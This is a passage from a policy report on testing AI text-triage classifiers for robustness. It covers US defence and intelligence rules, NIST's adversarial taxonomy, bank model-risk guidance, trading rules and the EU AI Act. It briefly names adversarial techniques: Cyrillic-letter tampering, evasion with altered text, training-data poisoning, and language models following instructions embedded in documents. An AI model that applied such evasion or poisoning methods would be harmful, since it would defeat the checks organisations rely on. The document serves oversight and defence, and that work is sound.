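Reviewers cannot tell a Cyrillic "а" from a Latin "a" on an ordinary screen, but a program can highlight it. Reviewers should therefore decide whether a text is relevant and leave most of the search for tampering to software.

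Neither experiment resembles a long shift spent reading rejected texts. A reviewer who finds one miss a week may well stop expecting any, and the classifier's low score suggests that there is nothing to find. The service can hide the score until the reviewer has decided. It can also plant relevant texts in the pile to measure the reviewer's accuracy and give them something to find.

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate the person and the system together, including whether users can predict the system's behaviour and respond when it does something unexpected. The guidebook recommends testing for calibrated trust, meaning that users rely on a system only as much as its performance justifies. Testing the classifier alone would not show whether an analyst accepts all of its rejections.

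### Binding duties on American agencies

American agencies have had binding duties to evaluate their AI since at least December 2024, but most are general. The most specific are in the manual, which took effect that month. It covers systems acquired under defence rules by the armed forces and the defence agencies, which include the NSA but not the CIA. Test plans must include measures such as recall, though the manual sets no minimum for it. Certain tests must cover evasion, including adversarial examples. Testers must also make it possible to quickly detect changes in incoming data, and must support ways of returning to an earlier version if problems arise.

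It also excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. It would cover a BERT classifier but probably not a large language model that answers a question about the same document, even though the language model has the additional weakness of following instructions in the text.

Congress added broader duties in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (ETO AGORA, 2025) requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of its AI, including efficacy, safety and trustworthiness. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* (ETO AGORA) requires the intelligence community to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The standards must cover machine translation, among other uses, which matters for triage because a classifier can't recover what the translation has lost. Neither section mentions robustness by name or requires anyone to audit rejected texts. The Congressional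 Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team that must develop testing procedures for the whole Defense Department.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is robust. Agencies must also prevent companies from making material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would rule out unannounced updates to a tested classifier.

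The practical details depend on later documents. A governance policy was due by September 3, and standard test methods were due for internal review by October 3. Neither appears to have been published by early December, and parts of the test methods may be classified. The memorandum also requires defence and intelligence agencies to align their existing policies with it, so the 2024 manual may change.

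### Advice for testers and banks

The defence guidebook is advice. According to a slide from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is also voluntary (Finadium, *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems*). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives engineers a common vocabulary, such as "evasion" for misleading a trained classifier with altered text and "poisoning" for corrupting its training data with fakes. The taxonomy can help a buyer list the attacks that a vendor should test, but it does not specify how much recall to demand.

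American bank regulators replaced their guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends independent criticism of models, continued monitoring, validation of vendor products, and comparison of a model's outputs with what happened. For a triage system, that comparison requires an audit, because the bank doesn't learn what was in a rejected message unless somebody reads it.

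The guidance is mainly for banks with more than \$30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so it covers a FinBERT classifier but not the trading agents that Wang and Saxena tested.

### Trading rules and the EU AI Act

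Rules on trading and market abuse impose firmer duties. Ren and colleagues explain that EU investment firms must test trading algorithms before using them, apply controls before each trade, monitor trading in real time and keep records. The European Securities and Markets Authority holds a firm fully responsible for an algorithm even if another company supplied it. American brokers must keep records that allow regulators to reconstruct their orders, but when an AI agent places an order, these records no longer show why.

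The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires trading venues and firms that professionally arrange trades to have effective systems for detecting insider dealing and market manipulation, and its detailed rules also require human analysis. In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires its members to review business correspondence. These rules make firms responsible for showing that their systems are effective, but do not set a required recall for the software that scans messages.

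The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to resist adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and its requirements include measures against inputs designed to make a model err. An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) delayed this duty for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, 2026).

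Even then, Article 15 will cover only part of the field. The high-risk uses include law enforcement, employment and credit assessment, but not scoring headlines for trading. A bank's system for scanning employees' chats might count as high-risk, because the employment category includes software that monitors workers' behaviour.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates it. The Act therefore does not require an army's triage system to withstand adversarial examples. If the police later used the same classifier to investigate ordinary crime, the exclusion would not cover that use.
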